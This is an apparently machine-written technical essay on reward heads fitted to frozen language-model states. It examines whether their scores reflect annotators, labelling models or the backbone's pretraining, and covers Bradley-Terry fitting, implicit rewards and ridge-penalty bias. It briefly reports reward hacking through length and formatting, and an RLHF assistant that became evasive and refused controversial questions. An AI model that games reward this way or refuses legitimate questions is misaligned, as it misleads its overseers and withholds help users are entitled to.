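# Whose Values a Reward Head on a Frozen Language Model Measures

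## What a reward head is and where its score can come from

A reward head is a small scorer attached to a language model. It takes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a request and a reply, and turns them into a single number, the reward, which should be higher for replies that people prefer. The head is often one linear layer, which computes a weighted sum. Researchers fit its weights to choices between replies, sometimes only a few hundred, and leave the language model unchanged. Because the head is much smaller than the model, most of the computation behind a score was in place before anyone collected those choices, which makes it hard to know whose preferences the score reflects.

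A language model is first pretrained, which means a developer adjusts its weights until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well on a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, does little more than continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Further training on instructions, demonstrations or preferences is called alignment training, and a model that has had it is called an aligned model.

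The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the base model on example requests and answers. People then compare replies, and the developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

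A reward head takes a language model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for a token at each layer. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, each vector has 2,048 entries. The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at the last token of a reply can carry information about the request and the whole reply. Most heads use that vector. The model that supplies the vectors is called the backbone, and the vectors are called frozen states if the backbone's weights stay fixed.

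### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The raw material for a head is usually the preference pair: one request, two replies, and a label recording which reply somebody preferred. The label is a bare choice and the head has to produce a graded score. What links them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rate sports teams from match results:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

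Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as r(A) rises further above r(B).

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example with two answers to the question of what mitochondria do in a cell. One is short and correct, and the other is long and says that mitochondria make proteins. An open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored the short answer 1.23 and the long one −0.92. The difference is 2.15, and sigmoid(2.15) is about 0.90, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick the short answer about 90% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change that prediction, because only the differences between scores for replies to the same request are meaningful.

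Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives the label. In this case, the loss is 0.11 if the annotator picked the short answer and 2.26 if they picked the long one. Pairs that the scores put in the wrong order therefore affect the weights most. The formula also uses a single scale for all annotators, so where they disagree, the fitted score is a compromise.

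Huo and colleagues point out that the winning answer in the mitochondria pair is both more accurate and more concise, so the gap of 2.15 could come from either quality or from both.

### Training the whole model or only the head

The head of an ordinary reward model is a final linear layer that the developer adds to a language model, usually the instruction-tuned one from the first stage of RLHF. The developer then trains the head and the language model together on preference pairs. The score is r = w·h + c, where h is the vector at the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and c is a constant. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on text, initialized its reward model this way, as a random linear function of the final vector of the language model it would go on to train. Its human labels were choices among four candidate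 replies.

End-to-end training changes both w and h. If annotators care about a distinction that the backbone barely represents, training on enough pairs can change the backbone to represent it more clearly. When the states are frozen, training changes only w. For a linear head on Gemma 2B, that means about two thousand weights, while the roughly two billion in the backbone stay fixed. Fitting the head can only pick out a direction that the frozen states already contain. A probe is the same device, but a researcher fits it to find out what the states contain, with no plan to train anything on its score.

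Many studies fit a linear head to the difference between two replies' vectors. Since w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B, such a head scores each reply on its own and then subtracts one score from the other.

Frozen states are appealing largely because training a head on them takes much less computation than tuning the language model. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) timed both approaches on 10,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. A three-layer head on stored vectors, with fewer than 0.6 million weights, took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Tuning Gemma 2B as a reward model took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card, even with a method that trains only small add-on matrices. The heads did as well or better when labels were few or noisy, and they matched the tuned model on harmlessness. They fell behind on helpfulness because the tuned model gained more from extra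 and cleaner labels. That pattern fits the idea that frozen states limit how much a head can learn from labels. However, the labels came from a stand-in reward model, so the comparison measures how well each method learns that model's judgments rather than people's.

### The reward implied by two models' probabilities

A score can also come from language models with no head at all. The reason lies in the last stage of RLHF. If reward were the only goal, training would soon produce text that scores well for bad reasons; Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list length, formatting and emojis among the usual ones. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, and maximise

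average reward − b × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over replies have moved from the old ones, and b sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known exact solution to this problem:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(r / b) / Z

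Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that request add up to one. To prove the formula, Lambert divides the objective by −b, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and gathers the terms into a single logarithm. This leaves only the divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula to minimise. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

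For example, a request might have two possible replies, A and B. The starting model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and b is 0.5. The formula multiplies B's probability by e², about 7.4, and after rescaling the new model writes B 65% of the time. With a heavier penalty, b = 2, the same reward raises B's probability only to 29%.

The formula also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

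r = b × log(new probability / old probability) + b × log Z

and the second term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it drops out of any comparison. The first term is the implicit reward. In the example with b = 0.5 it comes to 0.59 for B and −0.41 for A, which recovers the true gap of 1 from the two models' probabilities alone. Rafailov and colleagues put this quantity in place of r in the Bradley-Terry formula and so train a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

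In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any two models, under mild conditions, even if neither was trained from the other. The second model is what the first would become under some reward, and the log ratio gives that reward. Their β multiplies the reward in the exponent, whereas b divides it, but for a fixed positive constant this changes the scale of the scores and not their ranking. An implicit reward describes the change from one model to the other, however, not which reply the new model is most likely to write. With b = 2, reply B has the higher implicit reward, but the new model still writes A most of the time.

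### Three sources of one score

The score of a reward head on frozen states can come from three sources: the people who labelled the pairs, the backbone's alignment training, and the backbone's pretraining text.

The labels affect the score through the head's weights, w. In principle, reversing every label and refitting the head would reverse its ranking. Pretraining and alignment training affect the score through the backbone's vectors, h. Pretraining first arranged these vectors, and alignment training then moved them. Inherited values are the part of a ranking that comes from the backbone rather than the labels.

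There is good evidence that the backbone contributes to the score. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models show a related difference in their word probabilities, before any reward training. Both reward models were trained end to end, so the preference labels could change all of their weights. With a frozen backbone, the labels can change only the head, so one would expect the backbone's influence to be at least as strong.

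Alignment training also changes how a model's states separate preferred replies from rejected ones. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that the average states for preferred and rejected replies already differ in base models. Alignment training widened this distance by up to 40% on standard preference datasets, but shrank or removed it on PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from many backgrounds.

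The sources overlap. Pretraining text can contain replies that aligned models wrote, and models can also write the labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 3,766 labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43, to train a probe that then served as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) fitted their probes to verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A head fitted this way reflects the alignment training of both the model it reads and the model that wrote its labels, and no human annotator's choices enter its fitting directly.

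### What people prefer and what the model chooses

It is easy to confuse whether a head predicts what people prefer with whether a probe predicts what the model itself chooses. The device can be identical in both cases, but it is fitted to and tested on people's choices in the first and the model's choices in the second.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, derived scores from the model's own choices, without human preference labels. They offered a model two tasks at a time, recorded which it carried out, and turned those choices into a utility score for each of 6,000 tasks. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's states. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe's direction also causally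 affects Gemma's choices. Adding it to the states of one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the boosted task from about 1% to about 99% across the range of strengths tested. The same probe rated benign tasks above harmful ones by default and reversed that order when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. Because the model's choices depend on the role the prompt sets up, any claim about them should specify that role.

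*Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) mixes up predicting people's choices with measuring a model's own values. Kirin fitted heads to the frozen states of a model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, using HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices released by Anthropic, and tested how well they predicted further human choices. Kirin nevertheless interprets the head as a "model-internal consistency probe", a measure of how stable Ouro's own values are, arguing that Ouro had itself trained on human preference data. That training is a fair reason to suspect that Ouro inherited human preferences, but it can't establish this, since Ouro made no choices in the experiment to compare with the head's scores.

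A model's hidden states can predict human preferences better than its stated judgments do. Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 0.6B to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and its verdicts matched the human labels 49.6% of the time, which is chance level. A linear probe on the same model's states, fitted to 500 labelled pairs, matched them 57.7% of the time. The states therefore held some information about human choices that the verdicts did not express.

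A more common problem is that the annotators and the backbone agree. Suppose they would pick the same reply in 90 out of 100 pairs. A head that copied the backbone's choices exactly would then match the annotators 90% of the time and look like an excellent measure of human preference. Only the other ten pairs could show that it was copying the backbone.

### Why the source matters for audits and for training

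Gilg and colleagues suggest that probes like theirs could become an efficient way to measure how models value tasks and outcomes. An auditor who wants to measure this must fit the probe to the model's choices. A head fitted to annotators' choices may rank refusals of dangerous requests above compliance because the annotators prefer refusals, and the model could still comply with such requests. Someone who uses a head to learn what a particular community wants can make the reverse mistake and attribute the backbone's leanings to the community.

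Training on the head's scores carries this kind of error into the model. The penalised formula multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r / b), so any inherited values in r are reinforced along with the annotators' preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif propose to fit a probe on at most 500 pairs from an under-served population, use it to label some 50,000 more, and train on the result. If the probe has picked up that population's preferences, this saves a great deal of annotation. To the extent that its ranking comes from the backbone, the 50,000 labels reinforce the model's existing leanings. Huang and colleagues come closer to a closed loop. Their scoring head also takes in the hidden states of the model being trained, and after each round they refit it, without new human labels, on pairs made from the replies it scored highest and lowest.

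## Whose judgments the preference labels record

Researchers often describe the labels behind a reward head as human preferences, which is accurate for HH-RLHF, the set on which Kirin fitted heads. A small group of people made the choices in that set, following a company's instructions and comparing replies that the company's models had written. In other common preference sets, models wrote the replies and also made most of the choices.

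### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Anthropic recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and others through the freelancing site Upwork. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20 people initially supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and did not screen workers by how often their choices agreed with other people's. About 30 workers became regulars. Of the 28 who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white, 20 had at least a college degree and none was 55 or older.

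Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so a reward model has to learn the reverse of those choices. The researchers dropped choices marked with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

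Bai and colleagues write that they largely let workers define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, but their written guidance was fairly specific. They told workers that the assistant should be polite, turn down highly inappropriate requests, show humility on important questions and not pretend to have pets or a son. They also discussed difficult cases with the regular workers on Slack. If a head gives humble replies high scores, it may have learned the workers' taste or Anthropic's specification, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. The workers also didn't follow the guidance reliably. Although Bai and colleagues warned them about invented web links, they often preferred replies with links that did not work.

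Almost all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. At first, workers saw only replies from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample dialogues with a good assistant, and they made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Next, the model wrote several candidate replies at a time, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the workers' earlier choices selected among them. This stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Finally, workers made 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, between replies from RLHF models that Anthropic updated about once a week. So in 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, earlier workers' choices had influenced which replies later workers saw.

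Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only modestly, picking the same reply about 63% of the time on about 320 test examples, where chance would give 50%. The largest reward model, which had learned from the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because fitting one model to many choices averages out individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was harder than usual, since the reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The 63% measures agreement between researchers and workers, not between two workers, but it still matters for interpreting the accuracy of any head on this set.

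HH-RLHF also combines two standards that often conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on one, the models did much worse than chance on the other. A head fitted to both therefore learns a compromise, which depends partly on how many pairs of each kind are in its training data.

Anthropic did not want some of what the workers had taught its assistant. The workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) aims for an assistant that is never evasive. It keeps human labels for helpfulness but uses feedback from a language model for harmlessness.

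### Labels written by models

Other developers replaced the human labels. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took every label from OpenAI's GPT-4. The team collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four replies side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 preference pairs. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own replies.

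Datasets that share a name can record different judges' preferences. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a version of UltraFeedback in which each pair contains the reply with the highest overall score and one of the other three, picked at random. For its own experiments, the paper replaced GPT-4's judgments of those pairs with judgments from another model, PairRM.

Cui and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4's judgments match people's by having three students compare 400 pairs of replies. Ties were allowed, so random answers would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 represents the group's judgments at least as well as one of its members does.

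Average agreement can hide systematic differences, however. On 266 of the pairs, Cui and colleagues counted how often each judge favoured the team's models over a rival. The overall rates were similar, at 67.3% for GPT-4 and 64.3% for the students' majority. But on the UltraChat questions, GPT-4 favoured the team's models 61.0% of the time and the students only 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct GPT-4 favoured them 57.1% of the time and the students 68.1%. These gaps run in opposite directions and largely cancel in the overall rates. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the team's models 76.1% of the time overall, so a different labelling model would have produced noticeably different labels.

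Cui and colleagues write that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". When the annotator is GPT-4, a head can express GPT-4's values even if its backbone has none. Suppose a backbone has no leaning for or against cautious replies, but its states encode whether a reply is cautious. If GPT-4 tends to prefer caution, a head fitted to GPT-4's labels will give caution a positive weight, using the backbone's states only to detect it.

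Skywork-Reward, another common open set, mixes several kinds of label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the annotator for each part of its 81,973 pairs:

| Part | Pairs | Share | What decided the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from a reward model, ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
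| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule applied to labels that people gave |

Models labelled 83% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-annotated, but nobody compared its replies with each other. Its labels recorded whether a request was harmful and whether a reply refused it, and Liu and colleagues turned them into pairs by preferring refusals for harmful requests and compliance for benign ones. A head that learns to reward refusals from these pairs has learned the developers' policy. HelpSteer2, 9% of the set, is the only part where people judged how good the replies were.

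The developers' views also affected which Magpie pairs they kept. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to replies from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores before selecting pairs.

Liu and colleagues also describe an older collection of about 700,000 pairs in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. LLM Blender's dataset listing for Unified-Feedback gives its size, 1.79 million rows, but no breakdown by annotator. More recently, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model in place of human annotators to cut costs and allow large controlled comparisons.

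### Multi-Head ProbeRM: two models as teachers

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit five linear heads to a frozen backbone, and almost every stage of their method draws on another model's judgment. They start with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They train each one as an ordinary reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, using small add-on matrices, and then freeze it. The frozen states therefore already reflect one round of preference labels when they fit the heads.

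This round used 77,016 pairs from a later version of the Skywork set and 40,476 from HelpSteer3, which people labelled. If the later Skywork version kept roughly the proportions of the original, people labelled between 40% and 46% of all the pairs, depending on whether the rule-made ones count as human-labelled. ArmoRM labelled much of the rest. Wang and colleagues note that ArmoRM itself consists of linear readouts from frozen states and a small network that weights them. The labels from these heads therefore helped to shape the states that the next set of heads reads.

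The five heads learn from two "teachers", a term for models whose outputs another model is trained to reproduce. One is GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, and the other is DeepSeek-4.1-flash. Each gave every reply in 10,000 pairs a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Wang and colleagues averaged the two and fitted one head per quality, using 9,400 of the pairs:

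s = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(w·z + c)

Here z is a standardised list of the backbone's states from six layers, with 30,720 entries for the smaller model. The sigmoid keeps each score between 1 and 5, and the reward is the unweighted average of the five scores. The heads learn to reproduce the teachers' score for each reply separately, so fitting them doesn't use the preference labels, which record which reply in a pair somebody preferred.

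Human judgment influenced the scoring rubric only through 70 pairs of replies from HelpSteer3. For each pair, GPT-6.1-Sol proposed a rubric and Qwen3-8B used it to choose between the replies. If Qwen3-8B did not pick the reply people had preferred, GPT-6.1-Sol revised the rubric, making up to ten attempts in all. This worked for 68 pairs. An algorithm reduced the resulting rubrics to 29, and GPT-6.1-Sol generalised those into 25 criteria. None of the 25 directly concerns harm to people, although one penalises refusing a benign request without justification. Any preference for safe replies would have to come from how the teachers interpreted the rubric, from the first round of training or from Qwen3 itself.

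For the test, professional schoolteachers compared 1,000 pairs of replies from real educational applications, without knowing which models had written them. The heads' choices matched the schoolteachers' on 61.5% of pairs with the smaller backbone and 64.4% with the larger one, compared with 56.5% for Skywork's reward model, the best conventional one in the comparison. Heads trained on scores from two language models could therefore predict, to some extent, the choices of people who had labelled none of the training data. But the heads disagreed with the schoolteachers on more than a third of the pairs, and overall accuracy does not show whether those disagreements follow the teacher models' preferences.

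Over four benchmarks, including the schoolteachers' pairs, the two versions averaged 66.0% and 68.1%. Without the first round of preference training, the averages fell only to 64.7% and 66.0%. The reward models from that first round, used without the five heads, scored 61.3% and 62.5%. Judging by these averages, the teacher models' scores added more than the 95,017 preference pairs did. The heads use more layers than the ordinary reward model, but the extra layers explain little of the gain, since heads that used only the last layer averaged 65.2% and 67.9%.

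In a further experiment, DeepSeek-4.1-flash edited 200 good replies to damage one quality at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Each kind of edit lowered the score for the quality it targeted more than the scores for the other four. Averaged over the five heads, however, the reward fell by about 0.73 points for damaged clarity and only 0.10 for damaged accuracy. The clarity edits may have been more severe. If they were not, the reward is much more sensitive to presentation than to factual errors, and someone would have to examine the teachers' scores to see whether they share that emphasis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can audit GPT-6.1-Sol's scores, or reproduce them once OpenAI changes the model.

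### Whose opinions reward models match

One can also compare a score with opinion surveys to see whose preferences it expresses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models. It took questions from OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from US surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups, and from PRISM, whose respondents come from many backgrounds.

Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores r into shares:

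share of an answer = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all answers

For each question, agreement with a group is one minus the distance between these shares and the group's own, where the distance is a fraction of the largest possible. These values are then averaged over questions, and 1 is a perfect match. For example, if a model scores two answers 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. If the group splits evenly, the distance is 0.23 and the agreement is 0.77.

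On PRISM, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.930 for a reward model built on Pythia 7B to 0.732 for one called Beaver. The choice of reward model affected agreement more than the choice of demographic group did, but the order of the groups was fairly stable. On OpinionQA, different reward models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

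Part of that order could come from how agreement is measured. A reward model that scores two answers equally gives each a 50% share. Its agreement is then 1.0 with a group that splits evenly and 0.5 with a unanimous group, whatever the question. If several models give fairly flat scores, they will all appear closest to groups with divided opinions and furthest from groups with uniform ones, which fits the low rank of the political extremes. The study also can't show whether a model's opinions come from the annotators or the backbone, because the seven models differ in both. One of them, UltraRM, is Cui and colleagues' own reward model, which learned from a mix of GPT-4's scores and human choices.

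Elle then tried to move the scores toward particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. All three changed agreement by small but statistically significant amounts (effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064). Most models matched the target groups better without the added text. On a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better to such prompts.

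## What the labels decide and what the frozen states decide

A linear head gives a reply the score r = w·h, apart from a constant that shifts every score equally. The labels affect only w, and a short calculation shows how far that influence reaches. For training pair i, let d_i be the state of the preferred reply minus the state of the rejected one, and let p_i = sigmoid(w·d_i) be the probability the head gives the recorded choice. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to the Bradley-Terry loss, commonly (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets its strength. At the best w the derivative of loss plus penalty is zero, which gives

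w = (1/λ) × sum over pairs of (1 − p_i) × d_i

The fitted weights are therefore a weighted sum of differences that the backbone produced. Reversing a label reverses the sign of its d_i. Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization* that the solution of any linear model with a squared penalty likewise lies in the span of the training rows.

Multiplying by the state of a new reply gives its score:

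r(new) = (1/λ) × sum over pairs of (1 − p_i) × (d_i·h_new)

The product d_i·h_new is large when the new reply's state points the same way as the difference in pair i. The backbone alone determines whether it does. So a label on one pair raises the score of every reply that the backbone places in the winner's direction, including replies the annotator might have disliked.

If two replies have the same frozen state, no set of labels can make the head score them differently. When people care about a feature that is missing from the states but tends to occur with one that is present, the head uses the present feature as a stand-in for the missing one. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) includes this effect when it splits a probe's fitted weights into several parts, one of which is signal that has leaked in from outside the available states.

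### What the score of a single reply means

A linear head scores each reply separately, even if it was fitted only to pairs, so it can't reproduce circular preferences. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any three scores will contradict at least one of those preferences.

Scores for different requests are not comparable, because whatever a request contributes equally to h_A and h_B cancels in the difference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score. This makes no sense if each model adds its own constant to the scores for each request, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The penalty fixes the constant by convention and adds no information about preferences. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the labels do not fix the zero of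 the scale either, so a negative score does not mean that a reply is bad.

### How the penalty favours strongly encoded features

The penalty limits the head's use of some distinctions more than others. The simplest example is ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty on the weights. Suppose the strength of people's preference between two replies is the difference in accuracy plus the difference in politeness, so both true weights are 1. The two differences are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and each has its own entry in the backbone's states, multiplied by a scale s.

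With weight w on an entry of scale s, the head credits the feature with w × s per unit. Ridge picks the w that minimises

(1 − w × s)² + λ × w²

The answer is w = s / (s² + λ), so the recovered weight on the feature itself is

w × s = s² / (s² + λ)

If λ is 1 and the backbone encodes accuracy at scale 1 and politeness at scale 3, the recovered weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for politeness. The head's raw weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so someone who ranked the two qualities by raw weight would get their order of importance backwards.

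Suppose one reply is better by 1.5 units of accuracy and another is better by 1 unit of politeness. People prefer the accurate reply, 1.5 to 1, but the head scores the polite one higher, 0.9 to 0.75.

If both features had scale 1, the recovered weights would both be 0.5. The scores would be too small, but their order would be right. So if alignment training tripled the scale of politeness and left accuracy unchanged, the same labels would produce a fair ranking on the base model but give politeness too much weight on the aligned model. A factor of three is large, but a smaller change would also have an effect. Galatolo and Beloucif's 40% refers to the distance between average preferred and rejected states, not the scale of one feature, but if the scale of politeness alone grew by 40%, the weights would be 0.50 for accuracy and 0.66 for politeness.

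Real features are rarely confined to single entries. In Hastie's general version, the penalty multiplies the fit along each principal component of the data (the directions of greatest variation, in order) by d² / (d² + λ), where d measures the spread of the data along that component, so components with less spread are shrunk more. There is little reason to expect a feature's spread to match its importance to people. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output one hard feature, whether a sum was odd or even, along with a varying number of easy ones. The easy features took up the top components, and each additional one moved the hard feature down by one component.

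More data reduces the tilt if the total penalty stays fixed. With ten times as many pairs, λ in the formula falls to 0.1 and the recovered weights rise to 0.91 and 0.99. Some software sets the penalty per example, so the researcher has to lower it by hand to get this benefit. Even without a penalty, some tilt can remain because gradient descent learns large-scale features first. Ten steps from zero with a step size of 0.05 would recover 0.40 of accuracy and over 0.99 of politeness.

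Another remedy is to rescale the states. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the ridge fit depends on how the variables are scaled, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a form of the penalty that keeps the predictions the same when a variable is rescaled. Researchers often standardise by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues did this with means and standard deviations from the 18,800 replies in their training pairs.

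In the two-feature example, standardising solves the problem completely. In a real backbone it may not, since many entries can carry the same feature. Suppose nine entries all carry politeness, each at scale 1. Ridge gives identical variables identical weights, here 0.1 each, so together they credit politeness with 0.9, exactly as one entry at scale 3 would. To correct for this, one would have to equalise the principal components, not just the entries. But *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) found, in image classifiers, that the later components can hold useful signal but also give a probe more room to fit wrong labels. With a few hundred noisy preference labels, favouring the strong components may well give better accuracy, even though it lets the backbone determine more of the ranking.

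A hidden layer in the head adds its own bias toward larger features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained classifiers on artificial data with two features, one that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable one at up to 64 times the scale. Linear networks relied on the two features roughly as the optimal classifier does. Networks with one layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, relied too much on the larger feature, and greater depth made this worse. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer case, that a ReLU network always relies more on the larger feature when both are equally reliable. The head in *OR Else* has such a layer, with about a million weights fitted to 8,000 pairs, so limiting the penalty would not be enough to rule out this bias.

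### When two features agree on every training pair

More data removes the tilt only if the two features vary separately. Suppose people value only accuracy, but alignment training has given the backbone a strong representation of the habit of ending replies with an offer of further help. If the more accurate reply in every training pair is also the one with the offer, the features are confounded, and a head can fit the labels equally well by using accuracy, the offer or a mix of both.

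The penalty then determines the weights according to the features' scales. The table gives the recovered weights for accuracy at scale 1 and the offer at scale 3, with noiseless labels and a fixed total penalty that corresponds to λ = 1 at 100 pairs. The true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for the offer.

| Training pairs | Accuracy, if the features always agree | Offer, if they always agree | Accuracy, if they agree on 95% of pairs | Offer, if they agree on 95% |
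|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

When the features always agree, ten thousand labels do no better than a hundred. Standardising the features would only split the credit evenly between them. Held-out pairs from the same source would not expose the problem, because the head would rank them all correctly and fail only on a new kind of pair, where the accurate reply lacks the offer. If 5% of the pairs separate the features, the head learns to tell the features apart almost entirely from those pairs, and enough of them bring it close to the truth. With 100 pairs, it still gets every separating pair wrong. Pairs collected on purpose to separate the features (the conflict pairs discussed later) are therefore far more useful than the same number of ordinary pairs.

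Real reward models also agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, backbone included, which made 25 per task at each size. On Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, the 25 largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new replies, they chose differently more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more. The preference labels were identical throughout, so they must have left many of those choices open, and pretraining decided them.

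*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward heads can disagree even when they share a frozen backbone. Ten heads of 2,048 weights each were trained on the same preference data, using the states of Gemma-2B-it, an aligned model, and their scores differed by more than a constant shift. I don't think confounding alone explains this, because the loss for a linear head has no separate local minima. Heads trained to the end on sufficiently varied pairs should converge to the same weights, so unfinished training probably explains part of the disagreement.

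The choice of training pairs can also change which signal a head extracts from the same frozen states. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) fitted linear heads to a frozen model of images and text, using altered captions in place of human preferences. Heads with similar benchmark scores had different strengths. Refitting on checked outputs from the model that would use the reward improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

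### Reading hidden states and reading token probabilities

A developer can train an implicit reward and an explicit head on the same pairs, with the same loss and the same backbone. The only difference is that the explicit head computes the reward from a hidden state, while the implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. Implicit rewards still tend to do worse on new replies, and a theorem published in 2026 gives one reason.

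The theorem assumes that the hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only w for the explicit reward and only the unembedding matrix for the implicit reward. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token and converts a hidden state into token probabilities. The theorem also assumes that every reply is a single token, that both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that training uses gradient descent with a small enough step. The test pairs consist of tokens that never occurred as replies in training.

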